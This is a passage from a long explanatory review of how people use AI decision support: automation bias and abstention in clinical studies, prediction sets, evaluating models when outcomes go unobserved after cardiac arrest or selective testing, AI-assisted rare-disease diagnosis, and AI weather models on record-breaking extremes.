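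Accuracy overstates how much abstaining helped, because it counts missed and needless treatments equally. Jabbour and colleagues note that missed treatment may do more harm in these patients. Suppose half of 100 patients need a treatment, and each needless treatment counts as one unit of harm and each missed treatment as three. The total harm is then about 67 units without AI, 89 with the wrong advice and 84 with the advice withheld. Withholding the advice undid about 40% of the loss in accuracy but only about a quarter of the added harm.

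The cases without AI always came first in the study, so clinicians may have missed more treatments later because they were tired. Comparing the two randomised groups avoids this problem, but the result is hardly more encouraging, because clinicians who saw the deferral message missed as many needed treatments as those who saw a wrong score.

### Why silence can look like a negative result

Clinicians may have read "the model defers to you" as "nothing found", according to Jabbour and colleagues. The researchers had tried to prevent this by having clinicians confirm, before seeing any deferrals, that the model "may or may not believe the patient has the condition" and that they should make their own assessment. One confirmation may not have been enough. The researchers also suggest *availability bias* as an explanation, meaning that people judge something more likely when it comes to mind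 easily. If the screen shows a high score for pneumonia and no score for heart failure, the clinician already has an explanation for the patient's breathlessness and may stop looking.

The error rates only partly fit the "nothing found" reading. If clinicians took a deferral as a "no", they should also have given fewer unnecessary treatments than they did without AI, but overall they gave about as many. Among nurse practitioners and physician assistants, unnecessary treatments fell from 36% to 28%, while missed treatments rose from 31% to 41%. Among physicians, both rose. These subgroup figures are very imprecise, so the cause remains unclear.

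Experience with AI may limit the rise in missed treatments when the AI abstains. Among the 181 clinicians who had never used a decision-support tool in practice, missed treatments rose from 30% without AI to 43% when the AI abstained. Among the 78 who had used one, they rose only from 35% to 37%, and accuracy returned to its unaided level of 61%. The study was too small to test this difference. The experienced clinicians were also older and more often physicians. Age or an interest in technology might explain the result. Being a physician probably doesn't, since missed treatments rose by 11 percentage points among physicians as a whole.

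An earlier experiment by Bondi and colleagues (2022) on a wildlife conservation task was more reassuring, finding that deferral reduced the harm from inaccurate AI. Its participants saw either all of the AI's output on a case or none of it. Jabbour and colleagues think people react differently when some predictions are shown and others are hidden. A hospital could therefore hide every score for a patient whenever it hides one, but it would lose a lot of good advice. The 23 patients with the 28 withheld scores also had 41 other scores, most of which were right.

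A simpler remedy would be to repeat the explanation wherever a score is missing. Clinicians can learn from "The model defers to you" that they should decide, but not what the missing score means. A clearer message would be "Heart failure: not assessed. It may still be present." This study didn't test such wording, and it may not be enough. The survey already required clinicians to estimate the probability of each condition separately, including those on which the AI had abstained, and they still missed more treatments.

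### Advice on a cancer few pathologists know

Researchers at Asan Medical Center in Seoul studied fumarate hydratase-deficient renal cell carcinoma, a kidney cancer that is much rarer than respiratory failure and less familiar to doctors. It makes up less than 0.4% of kidney cancers, according to *AI의 희귀 질환 진단…최상의 판단 지점은 어디*, a Korean news report on the study (정, 2026). The World Health Organization first listed it in 2016, so most pathologists never learned about it in training. It looks like other kidney cancers under the microscope, and confirming it takes further tests that doctors order only if they suspect it. Doctors had initially suspected it in only 36% of the 39 patients in the study.

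The researchers trained an AI to recognise the cancer, using just 19 slides that showed it. Then 21 pathologists diagnosed 30 difficult slides twice, two weeks apart, once with the AI and once without. Their median accuracy was 60.0% without the AI and 73.3% with it. Averaged over all 630 readings in each condition, the rise was smaller, from 64% to 72%.

The AI alone was right about 25 of the 30 slides (83%), and no pathologist did better with its help. The pathologists could have done at least as well on these slides by always copying its answer. That would be a bad policy in a clinic. Half of the test slides showed the rare cancer, but where it makes up less than 0.4% of cases, most of the AI's positive results would be false.

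The researchers sorted the pathologists into two types by how they used the AI. The 14 "receptive" pathologists accepted wrong advice at a median rate of 0.8, and the seven "cautious" ones at 0.6. The AI was wrong about only five slides, so the medians differ by one slide, four versus three. The rates also count every wrong answer that matched the AI's, even if the pathologist had made the same mistake without it, as was true of 60 of the 75 errors the pathologists shared with the AI.

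Changes of mind are more informative.

| | Receptive pathologists | Cautious pathologists |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong without AI, AI right: switched to the right answer | 70 of 100 | 21 of 58 |
| Right without AI, AI wrong: switched to the wrong answer | 13 of 22 | 2 of 15 |

The receptive pathologists followed bad advice more often than the cautious ones, but their average accuracy rose by nine points, compared with four for the cautious group. Being receptive helped because the AI was right five times as often as it was wrong. With a weaker AI, being receptive could have done harm.

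Kim Namkug, one of the study's leaders, told 정 that the results show that skill in using AI is independent of diagnostic skill and experience. The two types were unrelated to specialty or seniority. But the study had only seven specialists in urological and kidney tumours, seven other pathologists and seven trainees, so it could have missed a considerable difference.

Abstention would have helped little here, because the slides the AI got wrong were also hard for the pathologists. Suppose the AI had abstained on exactly those five slides, and the pathologists had then decided as they did without it. They would have been right in 37 of the 105 readings of those slides, compared with 30 when they saw the wrong advice. That is a gain of seven correct readings out of 630, or about one percentage point, and the side effects that Jabbour and colleagues found could easily cancel it.

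For a disease like this, the AI therefore needs to do more than hand the decision back to the expert. An abstention message would be more useful if it included the next step, for example: "Cannot distinguish this tumour from fumarate hydratase-deficient carcinoma. Consider confirmatory testing."

People also need time to think about the AI's message. When pathologists had been right without the AI and the AI was wrong, those who kept their own diagnosis spent a median of 43 seconds on the slide, while those who switched spent 27. Reading more slowly may have protected the first group from the AI's error, or they may have spent longer on slides where they disagreed with the AI.

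### Trained physicians and plausible errors

A randomised trial by Qazi and colleagues gives reason to doubt that training prevents automation bias. The trial took place in Pakistan between June and August 2025 and appeared in *NEJM AI* in 2026, after a preprint titled *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, all 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course in using AI. They worked on six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT (GPT-4o), which about 70% did. One group received error-free suggestions, while the other received suggestions into which the researchers had inserted clinically significant errors.

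The errors lowered the physicians' diagnostic reasoning scores by 14 points. The newsletter AI-Rx gives the group averages as 84.9% and 73.3%, a difference of 11.6 points, so the 14-point figure is probably statistically adjusted. The newsletter also reports that only three of the six cases contained errors. If both groups did equally well on the other three, the loss on the flawed cases was about twice the average, or more than 20 points.

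The comparison group received correct advice, so part of the gap may reflect how much that advice helped them. The trial therefore can't show whether flawed advice was worse than none. In Jabbour and colleagues' experiment it was worse, with accuracy falling from 62% without AI to 50% with wrong advice.

Wrong AI advice can mislead specialists too. The trade magazine The Pathologist describes a 2024 experiment by Rosbach and colleagues, in which 28 trained pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells on slides, with and without AI. In 7% of cases, wrong AI advice led an expert to overturn a correct evaluation. The magazine calls acting on a wrong recommendation without checking it an *error of commission*. An *error of omission* is failing to act because the AI gave no prompt. Withholding a wrong answer can prevent an error of commission but cause an error of omission, which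 is close to what happened with respiratory failure.

The physicians in Qazi and colleagues' study knew that AI makes mistakes and were free to ignore its advice, so a general reminder such as "AI can make mistakes" is unlikely to help much next to a fluent wrong answer. If a system's confidence is below the threshold for answering, withholding the answer is safer than showing it with a caveat.

Warnings about individual answers might work better than general ones. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a follow-up trial of this idea with 72 AI-trained physicians. According to the trial listing on Syfrah, half the recommendations contain deliberate errors. The treatment group first sees ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical datasets and then gets a colour-coded confidence signal with each recommendation, such as red for low confidence.

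Both parts of this design would be risky for rare diseases. Accuracy on standard datasets is weak evidence of accuracy on a disease that barely appears in them, and a high figure could make physicians trust the system too much. The colours are only as reliable as the confidence estimates they represent, and most of GPT-6 Luna's confident wrong choices in the legal test described earlier would presumably have appeared in a reassuring colour. For a disease with twelve known patients, the label "Based on 12 known patients" would be less misleading than green or red.

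### When a list helps more than one answer

Instead of giving one answer or abstaining, a system can offer a prediction set, which is a list of answers built to include the correct one at a chosen rate. In *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) find surprisingly little theoretical guidance on how people might use these sets.

Their main objection is that a set doesn't show which of its members is most likely. If a model's probabilities are calibrated and the user knows nothing that the model doesn't, the probabilities are all the user needs to choose the best action, and replacing them with a set loses some of that information.

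The best decision depends on the probability of each disease on a patient's list as well as on which diseases are listed. Suppose the list contains diseases A and B. Treating for A does 10 units of harm if the patient has B, and treating for B does 4 units if the patient has A. A further test does 2 units of harm whichever disease the patient has, and the correct treatment does none. If a doctor knows that A has a 95% probability, treating for A is best, because its expected harm is only 0.5 units. At 70%, the test is best, because the expected harm is 3 units from treating for A and 2.8 from treating for B.

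A doctor with only the list could choose the option whose worst case is least bad. The worst case is 10 units for treating A, 4 for treating B and 2 for the test, so this rule always selects the test. Hullman and colleagues cite a proof by Kiyani and colleagues that, under the coverage guarantee alone, this rule is the best strategy for someone who wants to limit the worst outcomes. It is too cautious when a reliable 95% is available, but much easier to defend for a rare disease, where the 95% may be little better than a guess.

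The case for probabilities also weakens when the expert has information the model lacks. A doctor can examine the patient, ask about relatives and notice things that never reach the record. A probability calibrated on the record alone may be wrong for that patient, and a doctor who trusts it over the examination can make a worse decision. A list lets the doctor choose among its options, but experiments are needed to show whether doctors choose well.

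The experiments that Hullman and colleagues discuss show that people use a list in several ways. In an image-labelling study by Zhang and colleagues (2024), with about 1,000 possible labels, some participants chose an answer first and then checked whether it was on the list. Others read the list first to narrow down what to look for. Some also seemed to consider labels that were not on the list but were similar to those that were. Clinicians interviewed by Lu and colleagues (2022) wanted lists to help them rule out conditions that would make a treatment dangerous and recognise patients who should stay in hospital.

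In another image-labelling experiment (Straitouri and Rodriguez, 2023), people were more accurate when they had to choose from the prediction set. This makes sense when there are many possible answers and little time, because the set spares people from considering hundreds of wrong ones. A set is much less useful when there are only two possible answers, since it usually contains either one or both.

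However, requiring people to choose from a list would be dangerous for rare classes, because nobody can choose correctly when the list omits the right answer. Even a perfect botanist who had to choose from the ordinary prediction sets in Ding and colleagues' plant experiments would misidentify at least half of the photos of many rare species. Any list for rare diseases therefore needs a "none of these" option.

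People can also misread the coverage rate. Hullman and colleagues give an example with three possible answers, A, B and C, whose probabilities are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 before anyone sees the case. The system outputs the set "B or C" with 95% coverage. A user might assign 5% to A and split the 95% between B and C in proportion to their earlier probabilities, which gives 63% and 32%. But the 95% holds only on average over all cases, not for this particular set. Even researchers sometimes describe such sets as "personalised" measures of uncertainty.

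A label such as "95% certain to be one of these" makes that mistake more likely. If the developers have checked the coverage, a more accurate label would be "Lists like this include the right disease for about 95 in 100 patients overall, but they miss rare diseases more often." The developers should also state on the screen that a disease missing from the list is still possible, for the same reason that they should explain a withheld score.

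Doctors will probably treat a list containing a single disease as a plain answer, with the same risk of automation bias. A list of hundreds is in effect an abstention, and the system should report it as one instead of printing every name, because a doctor would probably read the first few and take them for the AI's advice.

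## Evaluating decisions whose outcomes are never observed

The experiments in the previous section compared clinicians' decisions with diagnoses that the researchers already knew. In ordinary use, a decision often prevents anyone from learning whether it was right. A bank never finds out whether an applicant it rejected would have repaid the loan, and a hospital that doesn't order a biopsy may never find out that the patient had cancer. Both are examples of the selective labels problem mentioned in the first section.

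### Prognosis after cardiac arrest

US hospitals admit more than 150,000 people a year after resuscitation from cardiac arrest. Many are in a coma, and doctors have to judge whether they can wake up. If the doctors see no chance, most families choose to withdraw life support. The patient then dies, and nobody can learn whether they would have recovered.

Suppose doctors withdraw life support from every patient with a certain brain scan result, although one in ten would have recovered with continued support. All of these patients die, so a model trained on their records predicts that the next such patient has no chance of recovery. The doctors withdraw support again and the patient dies, so the model appears to be right about every patient in this group.

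*Perils of Label Indeterminacy* (Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Elmer, 2025) studied 2,676 patients from one US hospital. Doctors withdrew life support from 1,650 of them (62%), so no one can know whether those patients would have recovered. The researchers trained ten models that differed only in how they handled these unknown outcomes. Six of the models used estimates from a panel of 38 specialists. For each of 1,428 patients, three specialists independently estimated the chance of recovery if treatment had continued.

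All ten models ranked the patients with known outcomes about equally well. The table shows five of the models. Its last column gives the share of patients taken off life support whose chance of recovery each model put at 1% or less. Doctors often use that threshold when deciding whether to stop treatment.

| Treatment of the unknown outcomes | AUROC, known outcomes | Chance of 1% or less, unknown outcomes |
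|---|---|---|
| Leave these patients out | 92.5% | 30.1% |
| Assume none would have recovered | 92.5% | 52.0% |
| Copy the outcome of the most similar patient | 92.4% | 23.4% |
| Use all three specialists' estimates | 92.7% | 6.7% |
| Use the most hopeful of the three | 92.6% | 0.6% |

For 323 patients, about one in five of those with unknown outcomes, one model estimated a chance of 1% or less while another estimated more than 10%. For one patient, the estimates ranged from under 5% to over 70%. Recalibration can't resolve these disagreements because there are no known outcomes to calibrate against.

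Each method also has a weakness. Assuming that the doctors were right is common in biomedical research, but it makes little sense if the model is supposed to improve on their decisions. A model trained only on known outcomes learns mainly from patients whose doctors were hopeful. The specialists' estimates avoid both problems, but the specialists gained their experience in hospitals where doctors withdraw support from similar patients. If all the specialists are too pessimistic, the models' predictions will be too.

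*Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured the downside of following the specialists. Of the 2,497 patients, 1,429 had unknown outcomes, in some cases because they died of another cause, such as organ failure, before anyone could see whether they would wake. For patients with known outcomes, the researchers used the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the model's probability and the outcome (1 for recovery, 0 otherwise). For the others, they measured how far the model's probability was from the specialists' average estimate.

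| Model | AUROC, known outcomes | Brier score, known outcomes (lower is better) | Average distance from specialists, unknown outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on known outcomes only | 88.2% | 0.116 | 41 points |
| Moderately adjusted towards the specialists | 88.3% | 0.230 | 12 points |
| Strongly adjusted towards the specialists | 88.4% | 0.407 | 5 points |

The AUROC hardly changes, but the probabilities for patients with known outcomes get much worse. Of those patients, 68% recovered, so giving each patient a 68% chance of recovery would result in a Brier score of 0.218. Both adjusted models had worse Brier scores.

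The inputs may explain part of the conflict, because they were mostly simple early facts such as age and heart rhythm. If two patients look the same in these data, a model has to give them the same probability, even if doctors at the bedside saw a clear difference and continued treatment for one but stopped it for the other. The two studies also seem to rely on the same programme of specialist reviews, so the second does not independently confirm the first.

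### Bounds from the known outcomes

Suppose a model makes predictions for 100 patients, the outcome is known for 40, and the model was right about 30 of those. Its developers might report an accuracy of 75%. But if it was wrong about all of the other 60 patients, its accuracy is 30%, and if it was right about all of them, its accuracy is 90%. In general, if r is the share of outcomes that are known and c is the accuracy among them, then

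r × c ≤ accuracy ≤ r × c + (1 − r).

Statisticians call this *partial identification*, because the data narrow the answer to a range without fixing a single value. The width of the range is 1 − r, the share of unknown outcomes, and it stays the same however many patients there are. With 40,000 known outcomes among 100,000 patients, it would still be 60 points. (The uncertainty that comes from having only a small sample is additional.)

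The same calculation gives only wide bounds on the recovery rate after cardiac arrest. In Shen and colleagues' data, 726 of 2,497 patients recovered and the outcomes of another 1,429 are unknown, so the share who would have recovered with continued treatment could be anywhere from 29% to 86%.

A wide range doesn't always prevent a decision between two models. Suppose both models answer yes or no, model A was correct for 30 of the 40 patients with known outcomes and model B for 25, and they disagree on only four of the other 60 patients. Where they agree, both are right or both are wrong, so the missing outcomes can change model A's lead of five by at most four. Model A is therefore ahead by between one and nine patients. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026) similarly prove, in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, that even with no assumptions about why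 outcomes are missing, the data can sometimes be enough to establish that another algorithm would be more accurate for both of two groups and no less fair.

### Three ways to narrow the range

The most reliable way to estimate the model's accuracy is a *random audit*, in which the hospital obtains the outcomes for a random sample of the cases whose outcomes would otherwise stay unknown. If it audits 15 of the 60 patients and the model was right about nine of those 15, the estimated accuracy is 30% + 60% × 9/15 = 66%. With so few audited cases, the 95% interval runs from about 49% to 80%. With ten times as many patients and audits, the interval would be about 61–71%.

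An audit needs no assumptions about why outcomes are missing, but it places a burden on someone. A lender would have to grant some loans it expects borrowers to default on. Doctors would have to continue treating randomly chosen cardiac arrest patients whose families had decided to stop treatment, which hardly anyone would accept. Audits are much easier to justify when they only require an extra blood or gene test.

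Random tests are also inefficient for rare diseases. If a disease affects one person in 10,000, testing 1,000 randomly chosen patients whom the system had cleared would find a missed case at most about one time in ten. The hospital could instead test half of the cleared patients whom a detector flags as unfamiliar cases, and 1% of the other cleared patients. To estimate the total number of missed cases, it would count each one found in the first group as two and each one found in the second as 100. This finds more cases for the same money, but a single missed case found in the second group can change the estimate enormously.

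Differences between decision-makers provide some of the same information without extra tests. Suppose a rota assigns patients to doctors, and doctor A continues life support for 80 of 100 patients while doctor B does so for 40. Since their patients should be alike on average, developers can test the model on doctor A's patients alone. If it was right about 60 of the 80 known outcomes, its accuracy across all 100 patients is between 60% and 80%, depending on the 20 unknown outcomes. Shen and colleagues credit this approach to Lakkaraju and colleagues, who proposed it in 2017.

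This works only if patients reach doctors more or less at random and each doctor sees many of them. For a disease with twelve known patients, there would be no groups to compare. The method also gives no information about patients from whom every doctor would withdraw support, and Schoeffer and colleagues found such patients in their data.

The cheapest option is to assume more about the missing outcomes. Under the *missing at random* assumption, patients with the same recorded features have the same chance of recovery whether or not their outcome is known. Suppose the 40 patients with known outcomes were 30 mild cases, of which the model got 27 right, and 10 severe ones, of which it got three right. If the other 60 patients were 10 mild and 50 severe cases, the estimated accuracy for all 100 is

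(40 × 90% + 60 × 30%) / 100 = 54%.

That estimate is precise and well below the reported 75%, but we can't tell from the record alone whether the assumption behind it holds. Schoeffer and colleagues conclude that it fails after cardiac arrest, because doctors' decisions also depend on things missing from the data, such as what families tell them. Weaker assumptions are easier to defend. If experts assume only that the model's accuracy on the unknown cases is between 50% and 75%, they can conclude that its overall accuracy is between 60% and 75%.

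### Heart-attack prediction that reversed

Selective labels can also make a model rank patients in the wrong order. Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer showed this in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (November 2026), using electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity. They studied acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart, as in a heart attack. Doctors confirm it by passing a catheter into the heart's arteries, which they do only for patients they already suspect of having it.

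The researchers trained three models on emergency patients who had undergone the procedure, to predict who would get a stent or bypass within ten days. Among such patients, the AUROC was 74–77%. They then tested the models on patients who had undergone neither this procedure nor a stress test. Nobody knew which of these patients had the syndrome, so the researchers checked who died or had another major cardiac event within 30 days. The AUROC was 38–48%, so patients who went on to have an event tended to get lower risk scores than those who didn't.

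The explanation is that some forms of the syndrome don't show on an ECG. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients with a normal ECG are ill. Doctors notice alarming symptoms or blood test results in most of the 100 and send 90 of them for the procedure, along with 45 of the 900 healthy patients. Of the 135 patients sent, 90 (67%) are ill. Now suppose 400 of 1,000 patients with an abnormal ECG are ill, and doctors send 90% of the 1,000 for the procedure whatever their symptoms. Of those sent, 40% are ill.

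A model trained only on tested patients, with the ECG as its only input, will learn that a normal ECG means higher risk. Among untested patients the reverse is true, with about 1% ill after a normal ECG and 40% after an abnormal one. The model's probabilities would be exactly right for tested patients, so checking its calibration on those patients would not reveal the problem.

The results depended heavily on which disease a model was trained to predict. Schubert and colleagues trained further models on 13,589 Chinese patients who had all had the procedure. A model for unstable angina, which often leaves the ECG normal, had an AUROC of 31% among the untested American patients. Models for three types of heart attack reached 68–71%. For one of these types, a blocked artery, 2.7% of patients in the lowest-scoring tenth had a later event, compared with 30.5% in the highest-scoring tenth.

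Later cardiac events are an imperfect substitute for a diagnosis. Doctors may also have spared very frail patients the procedure, and such patients die more often from other causes, which could explain part of the reversal. But the reversal also appeared in simulations without any frail patients. In those simulations, reweighting the tested patients by their ECGs did not prevent it. Only weights that included the information doctors had used, which the model was not given, restored the right order.

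### When a workflow selects its own evidence

The ECG models learned from decisions doctors had made without them, but a system that influences who gets tested also affects its own retraining data. Suppose it recommends a gene test only when it estimates the chance of a disease at above 5%, and it initially estimates 1% for patients with an unusual early form. None of them gets the test, so no new test result ever contradicts that estimate.

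Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, prove that retraining only on accepted cases can lead to a model as far from the right one as the range of possible models allows, even if the population never changes. They propose keeping the rejected cases in the training data and assuming nearly the worst about each one, within a plausible range. In lending experiments, this worked almost as well as knowing every outcome. But for a new disease, the plausible range may be too wide for the assumption to be of much use.

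In *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers should evaluate AI decision systems by their effects on decisions and outcomes as well as by their accuracy. A randomised trial can measure those effects even when nobody can judge individual decisions. The Swedish screening trial counted the cancers that appeared later in both groups. But such trials need far more patients than any one rare disease has.

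A study of unsolved rare-disease cases, published in *NEJM AI* in June 2026, shows that a careful workflow can still leave most outcomes unknown. According to OpenAI's *Using AI to help physicians diagnose rare genetic diseases affecting children* (2026), researchers gave the reasoning model o3 Deep Research the symptoms and filtered genetic data of 376 patients whom specialists could not diagnose. At least two team members reviewed each explanation the model proposed. A result counted as a diagnosis only after experts judged the genetic variant a likely cause, a certified laboratory confirmed it and the clinical team told the family.

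Eighteen patients (4.8%) got a diagnosis in this way. Seven already had a diagnosis from elsewhere that was missing from the team's records, so 11 diagnoses were new. The yield is encouraging for such difficult cases, but there was no comparison group. The review *Artificial Intelligence in Pediatric Cardiovascular Genetics* reports that Talos, an automated system for rechecking old genetic data, found diagnoses in 5.1% of a different group of undiagnosed patients. Much of the benefit may therefore come from rechecking cases with newer knowledge.

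The researchers did not measure how many false leads the model produced or how much work the reviews took. Co-author Alan Beggs gave the best clue at an event recorded in OpenAI's *How AI Helps Solve Medical Mysteries at Boston Children's Hospital* (2026), where he said that the model usually proposes two to six leads per patient and that possibly none of them is right. For 376 patients, that would be about 750 to 2,260 leads, or 42 to 125 for each diagnosis. If two people spent 15 minutes each on every lead, the reviews would take 21 to 63 hours of work per diagnosis. The true figure could be lower, because the reviewers concentrated on the most promising leads, or higher, because a single variant can take hours to rule out.

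*AI model helps some patients get diagnoses after years of uncertainty* (ABC News, 2026) gives a time of six to ten minutes per case, but this seems to cover only the AI-assisted search, not the reviews and laboratory work. The hospital now plans to measure false positives and clinicians' effort (Spichak, 2026, *How AI Is Speeding Up the Diagnostic Odyssey for Rare Diseases*).

It would also be wrong to count every unconfirmed lead as false, because some may be correct but involve a gene that researchers have not yet linked to a disease. The model's leads included the right answer for at least 4.8% of the patients, and the study gives no upper limit. The model also found the known diagnosis in both of two runs for 48 of 51 solved cases, but these results don't help much because they cover only patients whom doctors had managed to diagnose.

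Even recorded diagnoses can be incomplete. Spichak describes an early test in which the model got 19 of 20 solved cases right. When the researchers examined the twentieth, they found that the model had identified a second condition the clinicians had missed.

The reviewers could see the model's confidence scores and used them to decide where to look first, which could create a feedback loop. A correct lead with a low score is then less likely to be confirmed. If developers later used the confirmed diagnoses to calibrate the model, its low scores would appear more justified than they are. The hospital could reduce this risk by hiding the scores for a random share of leads and sending a few rejected leads for laboratory testing, though some tests would be wasted.

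### Agreement with experts as a substitute

When outcomes are missing, developers often measure how well a system agrees with experts. Research proposals are an example, because most never become projects. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) had models choose between two AI safety proposals in each of 92 pairs. The best model matched the experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans.

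With 92 pairs, a score of 60% has a margin of error of about ten points, so even the best model was barely distinguishable from guessing. Sarah Wang reran the test in November 2026 and reported that GPT-6.2 Astra scored below chance and two other newer models scored near chance. The sample is too small to show whether the newer models are worse, but their scores make it unlikely that any of them comes close to the human figure.

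A model's rate of agreement with experts also limits its accuracy only loosely. Suppose the experts chose the better proposal in 80 of 100 pairs, and a model agreed with them on 60. If the experts were right on all 60 of those pairs, the model was also right on the 20 pairs they got wrong, so it was right on 80. If the experts were wrong on 20 of the 60, the model was right on only 40. Its accuracy is therefore between 40% and 80%. A model that agreed with the experts on every pair would repeat all their mistakes and be right on exactly 80.

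Experts also often disagree with each other. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026), scientists agreed on 61% of comparisons between research ideas. The best ready-made scoring models were close to chance, while models trained on scientists' ratings reached 62–69%, which is higher than the scientists' agreement with each other. This shows that a model can learn which ideas scientists prefer, but the ratings don't measure whether those ideas would have worked.

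A more expensive approach is to create the missing outcomes. *TasteVal* (2026) recruited 24 experts to attempt the same research tasks as the AI systems, with at least two experts per task and the same limits on time and computing power. The best human attempt at each task serves as the standard. This replaces opinions about a proposal with the results of carrying it out, but it is practical only for research that produces a measurable result quickly.

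## Forecasting events outside the record

Weather is the best available test of whether people can trust a learned model on cases more extreme than its training data. A forecast doesn't change the weather, so forecasters can check it afterwards, whereas nobody can check a prognosis once doctors have withdrawn life support and the patient has died. Thermometers record even a heatwave hotter than any before it, and one summer breaks local records in thousands of places.

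Physics-based models calculate the next state of the atmosphere from equations for motion, heat and moisture. AI weather models instead learn which state tends to follow which from about 40 years of weather data. On average they now beat the physics-based models, and they run far faster. But the data contain few examples of record-breaking weather, and the learned patterns may not hold at temperatures never before measured in a place, where the equations still apply.

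### Record heat, cold and wind

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, tested the AI models GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi on weather over land. They counted an event as a record if it was more extreme than any value for that place and calendar month from 1979 to 2017 in ERA5, a reconstruction of past global weather. By this definition, 2020 had 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. The number of independent events is far smaller, because one heatwave breaks records in many neighbouring places.

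Across all 2020 weather, most of the AI models were more accurate than HRES, the high-resolution physics model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). For record-breaking weather alone, HRES was more accurate at nearly every lead time. The AI models forecast too few records, and their forecasts were too cool for hot records and too warm for cold ones. Their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the old record, as if the forecasts had a soft cap near the most extreme local value in the training data. This pattern was much weaker in HRES. The AI models also tended to miss the same records, so agreement among them is weak evidence that a forecast is right.

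### How a better forecast can look worse on records

These AI models give a single number for each place and time. Their developers trained them to minimise squared error, which is lowest when the forecast is the *conditional mean*, the average of all the outcomes still possible. HRES instead simulates one possible course of the weather, which can be as extreme as real weather.

Suppose temperatures on a given date vary around normal with a standard deviation of 4 degrees, and a physics simulation has a random error with a standard deviation of 2 degrees. If both follow a bell curve and the simulation is x degrees above normal, the best guess for the real temperature is less extreme, because a very high x is probably partly error:

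4² / (4² + 2²) × x = 0.8x.

An AI model that always gave 0.8x would contain exactly the same information as the simulation. The table compares their typical (root mean square) errors.

| Days | Simulation (x) | Conditional mean (0.8x) |
|---|---|---|
| All days | 2.0 degrees | 1.8 degrees |
| Days 10 degrees above normal | 2.0 degrees | 2.6 degrees |
| Days 15 degrees above normal | 2.0 degrees | 3.4 degrees |

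The conditional mean is better overall but worse on hot days, and its error grows with the heat, the same pattern Zhang and colleagues found. Scoring forecasts only on days when something extreme happened favours forecasts that exaggerate, because their false alarms on other days don't count. Statisticians call this problem the *forecaster's dilemma*.

Zhang and colleagues knew about the dilemma and ran two checks that reduce or avoid it. In one, they selected cases where the forecast, rather than the observation, exceeded the old record. In the other, they compared false alarms and misses at many warning thresholds. HRES did better on both. In the simple example, 0.8x would do at least as well as x on either check, so the conditional mean probably explains only part of the result, and these older AI models seem to have had a real weakness on records too.

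### Comparing whole ensembles

Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, removed the mismatch by comparing *ensembles*, sets of forecasts that show the range of possible weather. They tested two probabilistic AI models from Google, WeatherGen and WeatherNext 2, against ECMWF's physics ensemble on land temperatures in 2022. They also included a version of the physics ensemble statistically corrected using its past errors, since weather services rarely use the raw output.

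WeatherNext 2's Brier score for record heat three days ahead was 24% better than the raw physics ensemble's, and WeatherGen's was 21% better. The table shows two further measures, the first for lead times from 12 hours to five days and the second for three days ahead.

| Ensemble | Heat records above every forecast in the ensemble | Records observed for every 100 expected from the forecast probabilities |
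|---|---|---|
| WeatherNext 2 | 9–17% | 97 |
| WeatherGen | 11–21% | about 95 |
| Physics | 39–45% | 148 |
| Physics, corrected | 9–16% | 72 |

The corrected physics ensemble missed as few records as the AI models, but it did so by overstating the chance of a record. The AI models' probabilities were nearly right.

A miss rate of 9–17% may make WeatherNext 2 look worse than it is. If the 64 forecasts in its ensemble were perfectly calibrated, the real temperature would exceed all of them in only about one case in 65, averaged over all days. But records are more often days that turned out hotter than expected, so even a perfect ensemble would miss more than one record in 65. The second column is therefore the fairer test.

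London broke its heat record on 19 July 2022. Both 36 and 12 hours ahead, every forecast in the physics ensemble was too cool, while the AI models gave a substantial probability to temperatures close to the real one. The 2022 heat results contradicted Zhang and colleagues' expectation that probabilistic AI models would have similar trouble with records because they learn from the same historical data.

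The study covers only temperature, which is smoother and easier to forecast than rain or wind, and only one year. The ranking also depends on which dataset is treated as the truth. ECMWF's operational analysis, used for the main results, contains 795,818 heat records for 2022. ERA5 contains 622,799, and only 317,268 appear in both. When ERA5 was the reference, the AI models did worse than the physics ensemble in some comparisons.

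Wessel and colleagues therefore also checked the forecasts against 5,778 weather stations, where the AI models again performed better. But 50–52% of the station records were above every AI forecast, compared with 62–63% for the physics ensemble. Some of these misses probably arise because the forecasts describe areas about 28 kilometres wide, which can be cooler than the station itself, but they are still misses for someone at the station.

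The study also leaves open how the models would handle weather more extreme than anything in their training data from anywhere in the world. A local record can still fall within the range of that data, because a record July temperature in London would be ordinary on a summer day in Seville.

### Storms removed from the training data

The most direct test of this is to remove the extremes from a model's training data. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) did so with FourCastNet, an AI weather model, in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (A *gray swan* is an event that is physically possible but absent from the record.) They removed every training sample in which air pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals, roughly those with a tropical cyclone of Category 3 or higher on the five-step hurricane scale. For comparison, they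 trained another version after removing the same amount of data at random but keeping the strong storms. They then tested both versions on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023.

The comparison version forecast the storms' growth fairly well. In the version trained without strong storms, the forecast pressure barely fell below 980 hectopascals, although a Category 5 storm in these data has a pressure below 970. When the researchers started this version from an already strong storm, it forecast that the storm would weaken. Yet it was as accurate as the other version on global weather and weak cyclones, so the usual tests would not have revealed the problem.

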